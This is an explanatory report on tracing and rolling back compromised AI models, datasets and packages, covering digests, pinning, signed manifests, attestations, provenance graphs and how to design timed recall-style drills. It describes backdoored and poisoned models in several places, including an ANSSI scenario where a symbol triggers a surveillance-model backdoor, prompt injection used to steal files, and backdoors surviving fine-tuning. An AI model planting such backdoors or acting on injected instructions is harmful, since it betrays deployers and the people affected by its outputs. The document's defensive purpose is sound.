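# Tracing and rolling back compromised AI models and datasets: how drills test it and how fast it can be done

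## What it means to trace and revert an AI artifact

Few organisations build an entire AI system themselves. Most download models, datasets and software made by others, or pay for access to a model on a supplier's servers. Sometimes an attacker compromises one of these by tampering with it or planting something in it. The organisation that depends on it then has to trace it (find out where it came from and what it has affected) and revert it (return to a state without the damage). Security teams rehearse this in drills, in which an organiser announces a fictional compromise and the team works through it while being timed.

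An invented case introduces the terms. At 09:00 on a Monday, an insurance company receives a notice from the website where it downloaded a language model a month ago. An attacker had taken over the developer's account and uploaded an altered version of the model under the usual name. Since the download, one team at the insurer has used the model to sort claims letters. Another team has trained it further on the company's call notes and built a call-centre tool on the result. Both systems seem to work well.

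The company has to answer four questions. Does it hold the altered copy or the one the developer published before the break-in? Did that copy come from the developer's own page or a stranger's re-upload? Which systems use it, including any that one team set up without telling the others? And what can replace it?

### Artifacts and the parties that hold them

The insurer's model is an artifact, which here means any file or service that an AI system depends on. Its largest part is the weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights come with other files, such as a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works on, and a chat template, which puts a conversation into the format the model expects. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a larger model to one task. Datasets and ordinary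 software packages are also artifacts, as are models that a company uses only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a supplier's servers.

These artifacts pass through several parties. A data supplier collects the text or images, and a model developer trains on them. A registry, such as Hugging Face for models or PyPI for Python packages, publishes the result for download, and a cloud host runs the machines. The deployer, in this case the insurer, puts the finished system in front of staff or customers. According to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, different teams typically handle training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and deployment, and the model is kept in separate storage between these stages. Someone with access to any of those stores can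 change the file.

Duties are also split. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), providers are responsible for the model's soundness and the security of the servers that run it, while the organisations that use it are responsible for their own filtering, monitoring and incident detection. In the hypothetical case, the registry can take down the bad upload within minutes but cannot switch off the insurer's copy.

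An AI system contains more artifacts than most deployers would guess. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects in documented production use and counted 11,508 software packages that it depends on. For every line of code the builder of such a system chooses, the system includes nearly four more that the builder did not choose.

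### Answering the four questions

The insurer identifies its copy by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. An engineer computes the digest of the file on the claims server and compares it with the digests in the registry's notice. One check is enough if the engineers pinned the model, meaning they fixed the dependency to one exact version or digest, because every server then holds the same file. If the software requests the model by name alone, each server that restarted during the month may have fetched whichever file had that name that day, so the engineer has to check them all.

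In the usual safeguard, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes for large training sets gathered from the web, the publisher posts a digest and the downloader compares it with the digest of the downloaded file. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC New Zealand), joint guidance that cyber-security agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that this check only confirms that the file matches its source. It misses any change made before publication. The insurer's attacker published from the developer's own account, so an engineer who compared digests a month ago would have seen a match.

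Finding where the copy came from requires a provenance record, which documents who made an artifact, from what inputs and by what process. An attestation is a provenance record that its maker has signed so that later changes can be detected. Linked together, provenance records show a model's lineage, the chain of parent models and datasets from which it descends. In a backward trace, an engineer starts from a misbehaving system, works back to the artifact that caused the problem, and then to that artifact's origin.

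The insurer also needs a forward trace, from the bad artifact to every system, derived model and output it reached. For a popular model, that list can be long. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. One of them, a small text-sentiment classifier, turned up in 449 code repositories, 82 hosted applications and 24 further models that other people had fine-tuned from it. The warning stayed on the original model, and no single record linked that model to the rest.

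The model's replacement depends on the last known good version, which is the most recent one with evidence that it predates or escaped the compromise. Containment means stopping further use of the compromised artifact, whether or not a replacement is ready. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version and confirming that it works. The Coalition for Secure AI partly combines the two, listing a return to a prior model under containment in its summary but under eradication, the removal of the cause, in its detailed workflow. It is better to keep them separate in a drill, because the insurer can switch off its claims sorter in minutes without having a replacement, and a team that reports this as a recovery has misled its managers.

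### Why a model is harder to trace and revert than a program

When a program misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code and compare two versions to see which lines changed. Comparing two sets of a model's weights shows that some numbers changed, but it does not reveal, for example, that the model will now approve any claim containing a certain phrase. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can work out by inspection alone. Microsoft similarly tells incident responders that the root cause of a bad output is not a line of code, and that the same prompt may give a different output on another day. For the same reason, NIST holds that ordinary vulnerability scanning helps with some supply-chain risks but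 that detecting a poisoned model takes new methods.

Outsiders can check ordinary software without trusting its supplier if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets the same file, bit for bit. They can rebuild the program and compare its digest with that of the supplier's copy, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

Repeating a training run and comparing digests does not work as a check for tampering, partly because of how computers do arithmetic. They round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and the small differences compound over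 millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if an attacker controls the machines on which a developer trains, the poisoned model will still have valid signed records. An investigator who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different digest, but this does not prove tampering, because a second clean run would differ as well.

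NCSC New Zealand nevertheless recommends reproducible builds for models. This is sound advice for steps that give the same output every time, such as converting a file from one format to another, but developers can rarely make training reproducible. Cesarano and Monperrus would check the repeatable steps by digest and rely on a signed account of the process only for training.

Models also tend to have several parents. Some developers merge models by averaging their weights. Others distil them, training a small model to imitate a large one's answers, so that the small model inherits from both the large model and the examples used for the imitation. Software programs draw on many packages too, as Cesarano and Monperrus's own count shows, so they overstate the difference when they contrast models with software builds that have a single parent. In practice, the two differ more in how parentage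 is tracked. A package manager records which packages a program uses and enforces the versions it declares. Model registries record parentage only in part, and no standard tool checks that an adapter sits on the exact base model it was trained for. If the insurer had an adapter and forgot about it when rolling back the base model, the system might behave unpredictably without showing an error message.

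Deleting a bad package from a server removes its code, but deleting a bad dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it, because training has turned the examples into small adjustments spread across the weights. The insurer also can't count on its own later training to remove those adjustments. NIST cites research in which backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present) survived fine-tuning by later users, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

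### Malicious code, altered weights and poisoned data

What the insurer has to revert depends on what the attacker changed. Some model files can run code. Loading a file in pickle, a common Python format for saving objects to disk, may execute commands that an attacker has put there, and NCSC New Zealand notes that attackers can also hide code in installation scripts. The model may still give good answers while the code harms the machine that loaded it. Replacing the file with a clean copy is quick but not enough, because the code may have copied passwords or left the attacker a way back in. The insurer also has to rebuild every machine that loaded the file and replace every password and key the code could have reached.

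Altering a model's weights changes the model but not the machine it runs on. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attackers who modify a model's parameters directly to get the behaviour they want. The remedy is to restore the weights from before the change. For the claims sorter, that means replacing one set of files and testing the result. The call-centre tool is harder to fix because its weights were derived from the altered ones. The insurer has to repeat its own training from a clean parent model, which it can do only if it kept the call notes and settings it used the first time.

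Poisoned data consists of training examples that an attacker has planted to change a model's behaviour. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 demonstration in which a vision model reads a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. If the developer of the insurer's model had trained on such data from the start, no earlier clean version would exist, and the insurer could only switch to a different model or wait while someone trained a new one without the planted examples. Data that a system looks up while answering, such as a store of policy documents, is different because it never entered the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's remedy of removing the poisoned items and rebuilding the search index can then restore the system without retraining.

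The categories overlap. An attacker who fine-tunes somebody else's model on planted examples has used poisoned data to alter weights. The useful test for reverting is whether a clean set of weights existed just before the attack. An upload may also contain both malicious code and altered weights. At 09:00 the insurer does not know which kind of attack it faces. It is safest to assume malicious code, because such code can steal passwords that the attacker can keep using while engineers compare digests.

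### Three clocks

A drill measures the time to trace, contain and restore, each counted from when the report of the compromise arrives. In the hypothetical case, the attacker altered only the weights, and the day proceeds as follows.

| Time | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The registry's notice arrives | All three start |
| 09:20 | An engineer matches the file on the claims server to a digest in the notice | |
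| 09:35 | The insurer switches off the claims sorter, and staff sort letters by hand | |
| 11:10 | A search of download logs turns up the call-centre tool | |
| 11:20 | The insurer switches off the call-centre tool | Contain stops: 2 h 20 min |
| 14:30 | Engineers finish listing the model's origin and every system, derived model and output it reached | Trace stops: 5 h 30 min |
| 16:45 | The claims sorter passes its tests and returns on the previous version of the model | |
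| Thursday 12:00 | The call-centre tool returns, retrained from the previous version | Restore stops: 75 h |

The contain clock stops before the trace clock, as it should. Microsoft says the long-standing rule of containing an incident before investigating it applies unchanged to AI. An insurer that waited for the trace to finish would have left the claims sorter running for another five hours. A quick shutdown must still preserve the evidence, so the Coalition for Secure AI wants the weights and other records copied before containment begins.

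But the two clocks are linked. The insurer could not switch off the call-centre tool until somebody had found it, and it could not record 11:20 as its containment time until 14:30, when the search ended without finding a third system. A team that stops the contain clock at the first shutdown would have recorded 35 minutes.

A single restore time for the whole incident would also hide the difference between the two systems. The claims sorter was back in under eight hours because restoring it meant replacing files, while the call-centre tool took more than three days because it needed retraining.

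None of the clocks covers the month before the notice, when the altered model was sorting real claims. Rolling back the model affects only new letters, so those already sorted stay as they are until someone rechecks them using the list from the forward trace.

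## Designing the exercise

The insurer's time of about two hours to find its call-centre tool was invented, like the rest of the case. A real organisation can learn its own time only by having its engineers search for something that is actually there. Most public exercises on compromised AI suppliers have instead been discussions, in which the organiser tells participants what investigators have found and asks what they would do next. These discussions are useful, and two have published scenarios that anyone can reuse, but they don't measure how quickly or completely an organisation can trace an artifact.

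### The CISA exercise of June 2024

The best documented example is the US federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, which the cyber-security agency CISA held in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scripted crisis without touching real systems. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also sent officials, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

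The scenario follows a company whose spam filter was fine-tuned on a poisoned open dataset. It also includes a fake update to an open model, one that anyone may download. Investigators identify the dataset on day 8 of the story, and the company has shut off the filter by day 21.

An earlier version had run well for six months, which makes it an obvious candidate for the last known good version. This is the most interesting fact in the script for a drill of the kind described here. Yet CISA's published discussion questions appear not to cover whether the company could restore that version, who would still have a copy, or how long the tracing would take. The script simply provides the result of the tracing on Day 8. The participants could not have timed themselves either, because four hours for 21 fictional days leaves at most eleven minutes a day.

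CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists three aims, which were to explore how companies and governments share information, examine how companies respond to an incident with several stages, and find weak points in their plans. By that measure, the afternoon exercise succeeded. Axios reported that CISA learned whom to call in the private sector when an AI incident happens, and that the companies learned whom to call in government. These contacts are useful because a backward trace that crosses from one company to another can stall for days when nobody has the right phone number.

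An organiser reusing the scenario can fill the gap with two requests. On day 8, the organiser can ask participants to list every system in their own organisation that was trained on a particular real dataset, and note when the list is ready. On day 21, the organiser can ask them to fetch the previous version of a particular real model and show it to the room.

### Later exercises and the playbook

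CISA's second exercise tested a draft of its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators adopting AI. CISA has posted only the first exercise's scenario, so outsiders cannot rerun the second. The final playbook, published in January 2025, again deals with communication, guiding AI providers, developers and adopters in voluntarily sharing information about threats and incidents. CISA has since moved its announcement of the playbook to an archive for material that may no longer reflect current policy.

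The French cyber-security agency ANSSI ran an exercise closer to this subject on 11 February 2025, at the end of an international AI summit in Paris. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with another 50 people leading and observing. ANSSI spread the AI and security specialists evenly across the crisis rooms because it thought the two professions cooperated too little. Each room had one facilitator who knew crisis management and another who knew AI security.

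Both halves of the French scenario involve the same fictional AI supplier. In the first, researchers publish a vulnerability in the supplier's open-source office assistant. Opportunistic attackers then extract confidential files from a finance company using prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into text that a model reads. In the second, a state-backed attacker has been inside the supplier's network for some time and has poisoned the training data of a video-surveillance model. ANSSI explained this in a briefing that facilitators had to keep from the players. After an airport deploys the model, the attacker shows a particular symbol to a camera. This triggers a backdoor in the model and causes a false alarm that empties the airport.

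ANSSI gave the rooms eleven sets of questions. One included how an organisation would analyse past data to retrace an attack, but none covered how long this would take or which version the airport could go back to. The participants raised some of this on their own. According to ANSSI's summary of their answers, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, they said that patching a model is hard because an update may disrupt the fine-tuning a customer has done on top of it. They suggested temporarily swapping in a corrected version "if possible", a "controlled downgrade" of critical systems, and continuity plans that bypass a compromised supplier. They would also disconnect an affected machine from the internet but leave it powered on to preserve evidence. These are sensible answers, but nobody had to produce the corrected version or carry out the downgrade, and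 the summary does not define "controlled downgrade".

ANSSI has published the exercise kit in English, and it is easy to adapt. An organiser could replace the airport's cameras with the organisation's own AI system and require the team to name the exact model file on each server.

Later exercises have mostly dealt with problems other than compromised AI supply chains. In the scenario for REMPAR25, another ANSSI exercise, attackers tampered with a widely used application to reach the many French organisations that relied on it. Afnic, which manages France's internet domain names and took part, describes a supply-chain attack, but the target was ordinary software. The event described in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) was about how AI could help defenders. In the exercises covered by *Insights from table-top exercises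 in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers in a crisis where criminals misused a fictional government-backed model, but nobody had tampered with the model's supply chain.

According to their published descriptions, none of the AI exercises made participants do a timed search of their own records. Official thinking in the United States is also at an early stage. In *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation from May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space".

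Real attacks have moved to places that these scripts leave out. VentureBeat (2026) counted four supply-chain incidents that hit OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta within 50 days. None targeted a model, and all came through the systems that build and publish software. In one, a self-spreading program used the publisher's own release system to release 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages in six minutes, and the packages carried valid attestations. Drills should therefore include at least one malicious software package with valid attestations, because a team that checks only models, or that trusts any signed file, will miss it.

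### Discussion, timed search or live rollback

ANSSI's general guide, *Un kit exercice, deux formats*, distinguishes a tabletop discussion, which ideally lasts an hour and a half to two hours, from a crisis simulation. For tracing and reverting AI artifacts, three formats are more useful, distinguished by what the team has to do with real systems.

| Format | What the team does | Clocks it can measure |
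|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Talks through a scripted compromise | None |
| Timed search | Looks for a named artifact in real records and on real machines | Trace |
| Live rollback | Switches off a working system and brings it back on an earlier version | Contain and restore |

A discussion is cheap and cannot break anything. It is the only format in which lawyers, buyers and press officers have much to do, and it quickly shows whether anybody has the authority to switch off the claims sorter. An organisation that has never run a drill should begin with one. Its weakness is that people answer from memory. If one team at the insurer set up the call-centre tool without telling the others, nobody in the room will mention it, and the discussion will end with a list that looks complete but contains only one system. In *Train as you fight*, a commentary on government agencies, West and Gologorsky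 (2026) argue that plans and checklists are not enough and that realistic exercises are needed to expose operational blind spots. They are right about this kind of blind spot in particular, because a discussion can't reveal a record that nobody knows is missing.

In a timed search, the organiser gives the team a notice like the one the insurer received, and the team searches its actual download logs, inventories and storage. Nobody changes a production system, so the risk is small, and the exercise mainly takes a day or so of several engineers' time. The search can reveal that the logs go back only two weeks, or that the one person who can read them is on holiday. With little extra work, the team can also fetch the previous version and load it on a test machine, though this doesn't show that the version could handle a normal morning's letters.

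Only a live rollback shows whether a team can return an earlier model to service. An insurer, for example, would take its claims sorter offline, have staff sort letters by hand, and then bring the sorter back on the earlier model. The team might discover that an adapter fits only the newer model, or that nobody has permission to read an old file. It would also learn whether staff can do the work without the system, which matters even if the rollback fails. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan for that period. A live drill can test whether the plan works.

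A drill on the live system can cause a real outage. The organiser can limit the damage by starting with one of several servers, choosing a quiet hour, keeping the current version ready to restore, and agreeing beforehand on the error rate at which the drill stops. If a system's failure could injure someone, a full rehearsal on a separate copy is better, even though it proves less.

### Whether to announce the drill

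Announced drills are safer and easier to staff, but people tidy their inventories the week before, so traces go faster than usual. That is fine if the purpose is to get the inventories tidied, but it makes the drill unsuitable for measuring how long a trace normally takes.

An unannounced drill shows how long a notice of compromise waits before anyone starts searching, which an announced drill does not. A notice that sits in a shared mailbox from Friday evening until Monday morning adds more than sixty hours to every response time. However, staff who believe the notice might revoke passwords across the company, inform a regulator or warn customers about a compromise that never happened.

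A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that a drill will take place sometime in the quarter, without giving the date or the artifact. A few people outside the responding team know the details, and one of them watches from the start with the authority to stop the drill. The organiser also sets a boundary that everyone knows in advance, for example that no message leaves the company until this observer has confirmed that the incident is real. If the drill includes a live rollback, the people who operate the system should always know beforehand, because a surprise would test how they handle stress more than how good their records are.

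### With or without the supplier

A supplier knows things its customers do not, such as which uploads came from the stolen account and which training run used the bad data. Including the supplier in the exercise tests whether the customer can reach someone who has this information, which the CISA exercise showed to be a weakness. The supplier is essential when the customer reaches the model only through an API, because the customer then has no file to compute a digest from and can search only its own records of which systems called the service, when, and under what model name.

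The case for leaving the supplier out of a drill is that it may be of little help in a real incident. It may be busy with thousands of other customers, or an attacker may have broken into its systems, as in the French scenario. A drill without the supplier tests how far the organisation can get alone.

The two versions combine well. The team starts alone, writes down each question that only the supplier can answer, and sends them through the supplier's normal support channel. The organiser times the wait for replies separately. If a trace takes seven hours and five of them are spent waiting for one reply, better internal records would save two hours at most, and the organisation would do better to negotiate faster replies in its next supplier contract.

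### Planting an artifact with a known answer

If the team searches for a real model and reports 34 copies, nobody knows whether there are 34 in all or 300. The organiser therefore plants something harmless and checks the team's count against a list of where it went.

The easiest thing to plant is a marked copy of a small model that the organisation has already approved. Safetensors, a common weight-file format that cannot carry executable code, has room for free text at the top of the file. Adding a short note there, such as a drill number, changes the file's digest but leaves the weights, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. For a dataset, the organiser can add a row containing a nonsense sentence that occurs nowhere else, if no real training run will use the dataset. For software, an empty package is enough. All of these belong on the organisation's internal registry, never on a public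 one, where strangers could download them.

The planting then goes as follows.

1. The organiser computes the digest of the marked file and writes it into an answer key that the searching team can't see.
2. Copies go out along the routes that real artifacts take: a server downloads one, an engineer builds another into a container image (a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run), and a third lands on a laptop.
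3. Some copies get new file names, since people rename files in real life.
4. An engineer fine-tunes one copy on a test machine. The resulting model has a different digest, and the key lists it as a descendant.
5. The organiser adds decoys, clean files with the same name as the marked one but another digest.
6. On the day, the team receives a notice that identifies the marked file and begins its search.
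7. Afterwards the organiser removes every copy on the key, including those that the team missed. A forgotten one could set off a false alarm years later.

The notice has to identify the artifact by digest, because a version number can be wrong or reused. CISA's scenario alternates between versions 3.1.0 and 3.1.1, apparently for the same artifact. That slip is harmless in a discussion, but in a search it might split the team between two releases, and somebody might delete the good one. Even if the version number is correct, an attacker with the publisher's password can attach it to another file.

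A digest identifies a file's exact contents. SHA-256, the usual method, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. A model usually consists of several files, so the notice should give a digest for each one, including the tokenizer and chat template. For a model behind an API, the nearest substitute is the supplier's exact model identifier and the dates it was in service.

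The drill should deliberately test the limits of matching digests. Further training changes a model's digest, and so does saving it in another format, even if every weight stays the same. A team that only matches digests will find renamed copies but miss any model fine-tuned from the original, such as the insurer's call-centre tool.

### Trace completeness

Trace completeness is the share of planted copies that the team finds. If the organiser plants 40 copies and the team finds 34, trace completeness is 85%.

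Which six copies the team missed matters more than the overall percentage. Suppose that 22 of the copies were on servers, 8 in container images and 10 on staff laptops, and that the team found all of them except six on laptops. It found 85% overall but only 40% of the laptop copies, so the organisation knows it needs to improve tracing on laptops. If the six had been on servers that answer customers, the result would still be 85%, but the failure would be much more serious.

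A team could find 100% of the planted copies by listing every machine the company owns, so the organiser also has to count false alarms. If a team lists 34 planted copies and 4 decoys, 89% of its list is correct. In a real incident, each false entry could lead the team to switch off a healthy system. Descendants, such as fine-tuned models, need a separate count because finding them takes different records from finding identical files. If a team finds 34 of 40 copies and none of three descendants, a combined score of 34 out of 43 would not show that it missed every descendant.

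The total number of copies to find can also change during the exercise. If a nightly backup duplicates one of the planted files, the company holds 41 copies while the answer key lists 40. When the team reports the extra copy, the organiser should check that it is genuine and add it to both numbers, so a score of 34 of 40 becomes 35 of 41.

A more serious problem is that the organiser can plant copies only in places they think of. If the person who maintains the inventory also plants the copies, the drill will test exactly the places the inventory covers, and the result will look excellent. Somebody from another team should choose the locations, ideally an engineer who knows how colleagues really get hold of models. Even then, the 85% applies to the planted copies and gives only a rough idea of how the team would do with an artifact that had spread unobserved for a year.

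### What food recalls offer

Food companies have long run similar drills, called mock recalls. A manufacturer picks one lot, a batch with its own code, and traces it back to the suppliers of its ingredients and forward to the customers who received it. The company then checks that the quantities add up. Suppose it received 1,000 kg of a certain lot of flour, and its records show that 700 kg went into bread that it shipped, 240 kg are still in the warehouse and 40 kg went to waste. The remaining 20 kg are unaccounted for, so the team knows that its trace is incomplete without anyone having planted anything.

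The food industry also has deadlines for tracing. Issue 9 of the food-safety standard from BRCGS, whose standards many retailers require their suppliers to meet, calls for a traceability test at least once a year, with full traceability achievable within four hours. In the United States, the Food Traceability Rule requires companies that handle certain foods, such as leafy greens and soft cheeses, to give the Food and Drug Administration their tracing records within 24 hours of a request, or within a reasonable time the agency agrees to. Companies originally had to comply by 20 January 2026, but Congress has directed the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028.

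The four-hour limit is for completing a trace in a test, and the 24-hour limit is for handing over records. Neither is a deadline for getting the food off the shelves, so neither is a guide to how long containment or restoring production should take. An AI team that borrows the four-hour figure should use it only to time the trace.

Tracing a lot in both directions and testing every year carry over easily to AI, but the quantity check does not. Flour that goes into bread leaves the warehouse, so the kilograms have to add up, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. A registry may show that the insurer downloaded a file 12 times, and the team may find 12 machines that downloaded it, yet one of those machines could have passed the file to 50 others. Comparing the two numbers is still worthwhile, because finding only 11 machines would prove that something is missing. But a match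 proves very little, so an AI drill needs planted copies and can't rely on quantities the way a bakery can.

Food is also easier to trace than an open model. A food manufacturer knows which wholesaler bought each lot, but the publisher of an open model often doesn't know who downloaded it, and someone who uploads it again under another name has no duty to tell anyone. Bread made from bad flour is eaten or thrown away within days, so the exposure ends even if the recall misses it, while a missed copy of a model can keep running for years.

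## Records that must exist before an incident

Copying a model removes nothing from where it was stored, so an AI trace depends on the records that people and software made at each download, training run, conversion and deployment. If those records use a common identifier, an engineer can query a database and within seconds find every system that runs the model. Otherwise the engineer has to log in to servers and ask colleagues, and may need two hours to find a single system, such as a call-centre tool.

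### Digests and pinned versions

The digest is the best common identifier because it depends only on a file's contents. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on language models that handle long texts, provides a good example. For most of the models, the researchers' configuration files list the size and SHA-256 digest of every weight file. One mid-sized model has four such files, totalling 15.2 gigabytes. Each program recomputes the digests before loading a model and stops if one differs. For a few models, the configuration fixes only the version, and the program logs the digests of the files it loaded. Both methods let the researchers later identify the exact files used to produce each result.

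Pinning controls which version of a file a program downloads. Hugging Face and GitHub store each project as a series of commits, or saved states, and identify each commit by a hash, a fingerprint much like a digest. A branch such as "main" moves to the newest commit, and a publisher can also move a tag such as "v2". A program pinned to a commit hash gets the same files every time, or an error if they are no longer available.

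OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes what can happen without a pin. On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript library, and an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps then downloaded and ran a malicious version. According to OpenAI, this happened because the workflow used a movable tag instead of a commit hash and had no minimum release age, a setting that rejects packages published too recently.

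Customers who use a model through an API can often choose between a moving name and a dated one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", which the supplier can point to a newer model at any time, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which stays fixed. The customer should request the dated name and log it with each answer. The customer still has to trust the supplier to serve the model that the name refers to.

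### Signed manifests

A digest shows that a file hasn't changed, and a signature also shows who vouched for it. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers a whole model with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service.

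1. The publisher's software computes the digest of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and configuration files, and lists them in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary signing key to that account.
3. The software signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public log.
4. A downloader recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest.
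5. The downloader's software checks the signature against the certificate and the public log, and confirms that the certificate names the expected publisher.

People tend to skip the last part of step 5. A stranger who re-uploads an altered model can sign it with their own account, and the signature will be valid.

NVIDIA uses this format to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Because the signature is a separate file, it is easy to add to an existing model, but it can easily be lost when somebody copies the weights elsewhere.

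### Build attestations

A signed manifest records who published a model, but an attestation is needed to record how they made it. In-toto, a widely used open format, divides an attestation into a subject, which identifies a file by its digest, and a set of claims about that file. A companion framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what the claims should cover when the file comes from an automated build, including the build platform, source code and settings. For the insurer's fine-tuned model, the claims would list the digests of the base model and the dataset, along with the commit hash of the training script.

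SLSA also grades the systems that produce these attestations. Build Level 1 requires only that an attestation exist. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the attestation. At Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key. According to SLSA (2026), someone relying on a Level 2 attestation has to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they have to trust the platform instead.

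Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent AI lineage, partly because models have several parents and partly because their history crosses company boundaries. An attestation can list any number of inputs, so it can record several parents. Company boundaries are the real obstacle, because the insurer can attest to its own fine-tuning but not to data that its supplier never disclosed.

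### Bills of materials, dataset snapshots and deployment logs

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components and datasets inside a system. The two dominant formats are SPDX 3 and CycloneDX. SPDX 3 has dedicated profiles for AI models and datasets and can record that a model was trained on a particular dataset. CycloneDX lists models as components alongside software packages. Either format is enough for a trace if the bill of materials includes digests.

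Government guidance on the minimum contents of a software bill of materials was developed for ordinary software. The US Commerce Department's 2021 list requires each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies, among other things, but not a digest. A draft revision that CISA released for comment in August 2025 would add one. Neither list has a field for training data, so a buyer who wants that information should ask for it in the contract.

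Tools such as DVC and lakeFS version datasets much as commits version code. When an engineer saves a snapshot of a dataset, the tool stores the files under a permanent identifier and can later return exactly the same files. The training script records this identifier along with its settings. The snapshot should also include the date and source of each item, because an outside supplier may change its data without announcing it. If someone later reports that a website served poisoned text in March, the insurer can look up which snapshots include pages collected from that site that month.

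Deployment logs link these records to the systems in use. Each time a service starts, it should log the time, the machine and the digest of the model it loaded. Every stored output, such as a sorted claims letter, should also carry the digest of the model that produced it, so that the insurer knows which letters to recheck. The logs should be kept for longer than a compromise is likely to stay hidden. In the hypothetical case, the compromise stayed hidden for a month, so two weeks of logs would not have covered its start.

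### Querying a small graph

Suppose that a year later the insurer runs four services. It has a base model, a dataset of call notes, a version of the base model fine-tuned on those notes, and a quantised copy of the fine-tuned model, which stores each weight in fewer bits to fit on smaller machines. Seven records describe all of this. Real records would contain digests, but these use names to make them easier to follow.

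| Record | Item | Comes from or runs on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
| 2 | Fine-tuned model | Call-notes dataset |
| 3 | Quantised copy | Fine-tuned model |
| 4 | Claims sorter | Base model |
| 5 | Call-centre tool | Fine-tuned model |
| 6 | Loss adjusters' phone app | Quantised copy |
| 7 | Branch-office assistant | Quantised copy |

If the base model turns out to be compromised, the forward query searches the right-hand column for it and finds records 1 and 4, which lead to the fine-tuned model and the claims sorter. A second pass searches the same column for the fine-tuned model and finds the quantised copy and the call-centre tool. A third pass finds the phone app and the branch-office assistant, and a fourth finds nothing new, so the compromise has reached all four services.

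The backward query reads the table in the other direction to find possible causes. If the phone app misbehaves, record 6 leads to the quantised copy, record 3 to the fine-tuned model, and records 1 and 2 to the base model and the dataset.

Now suppose that the engineer who made the quantised copy did it on a laptop one evening and never wrote record 3.

| Question | With all seven records | Without record 3 |
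|---|---|---|
| Which services does the base model reach? | All four | Claims sorter, call-centre tool |
| Which services does the dataset reach? | Call-centre tool, phone app, branch-office assistant | Call-centre tool |
| What does the phone app's model come from? | Fine-tuned model, base model, dataset | No answer |
| Which services run the quantised copy? | Phone app, branch-office assistant | Phone app, branch-office assistant |

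The forward queries still run without errors and their answers look complete, but the insurer would switch off two services and leave two compromised ones running. Losing record 7 would have hidden only the branch-office assistant, so the records of training and conversion deserve the most care. The insurer can also look for gaps before an incident by listing every model in use that has neither a parent nor a download record. Here that list would contain the quantised copy.

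The engineers may not be able to restore the missing link by quantising the fine-tuned model again and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026) tried this in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* with eight quantised files from four public repositories. The publisher had released the original weights, the version of the conversion tool and its calibration file, which the tool uses to identify the weights that matter most. Using only this information and the tool's standard settings, they reproduced the weights in one of the eight files.

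Two facts were missing: the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that affects rounding. Writing record 3 would have taken a minute. With both facts, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor. They never matched the eighth, which came from an older version of the tool. When they recomputed one of the calibration files from the same text, none of its 186 entries came out identical, and using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. An organisation should therefore keep the calibration file itself, not just the instructions for making it.

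### How common these records are

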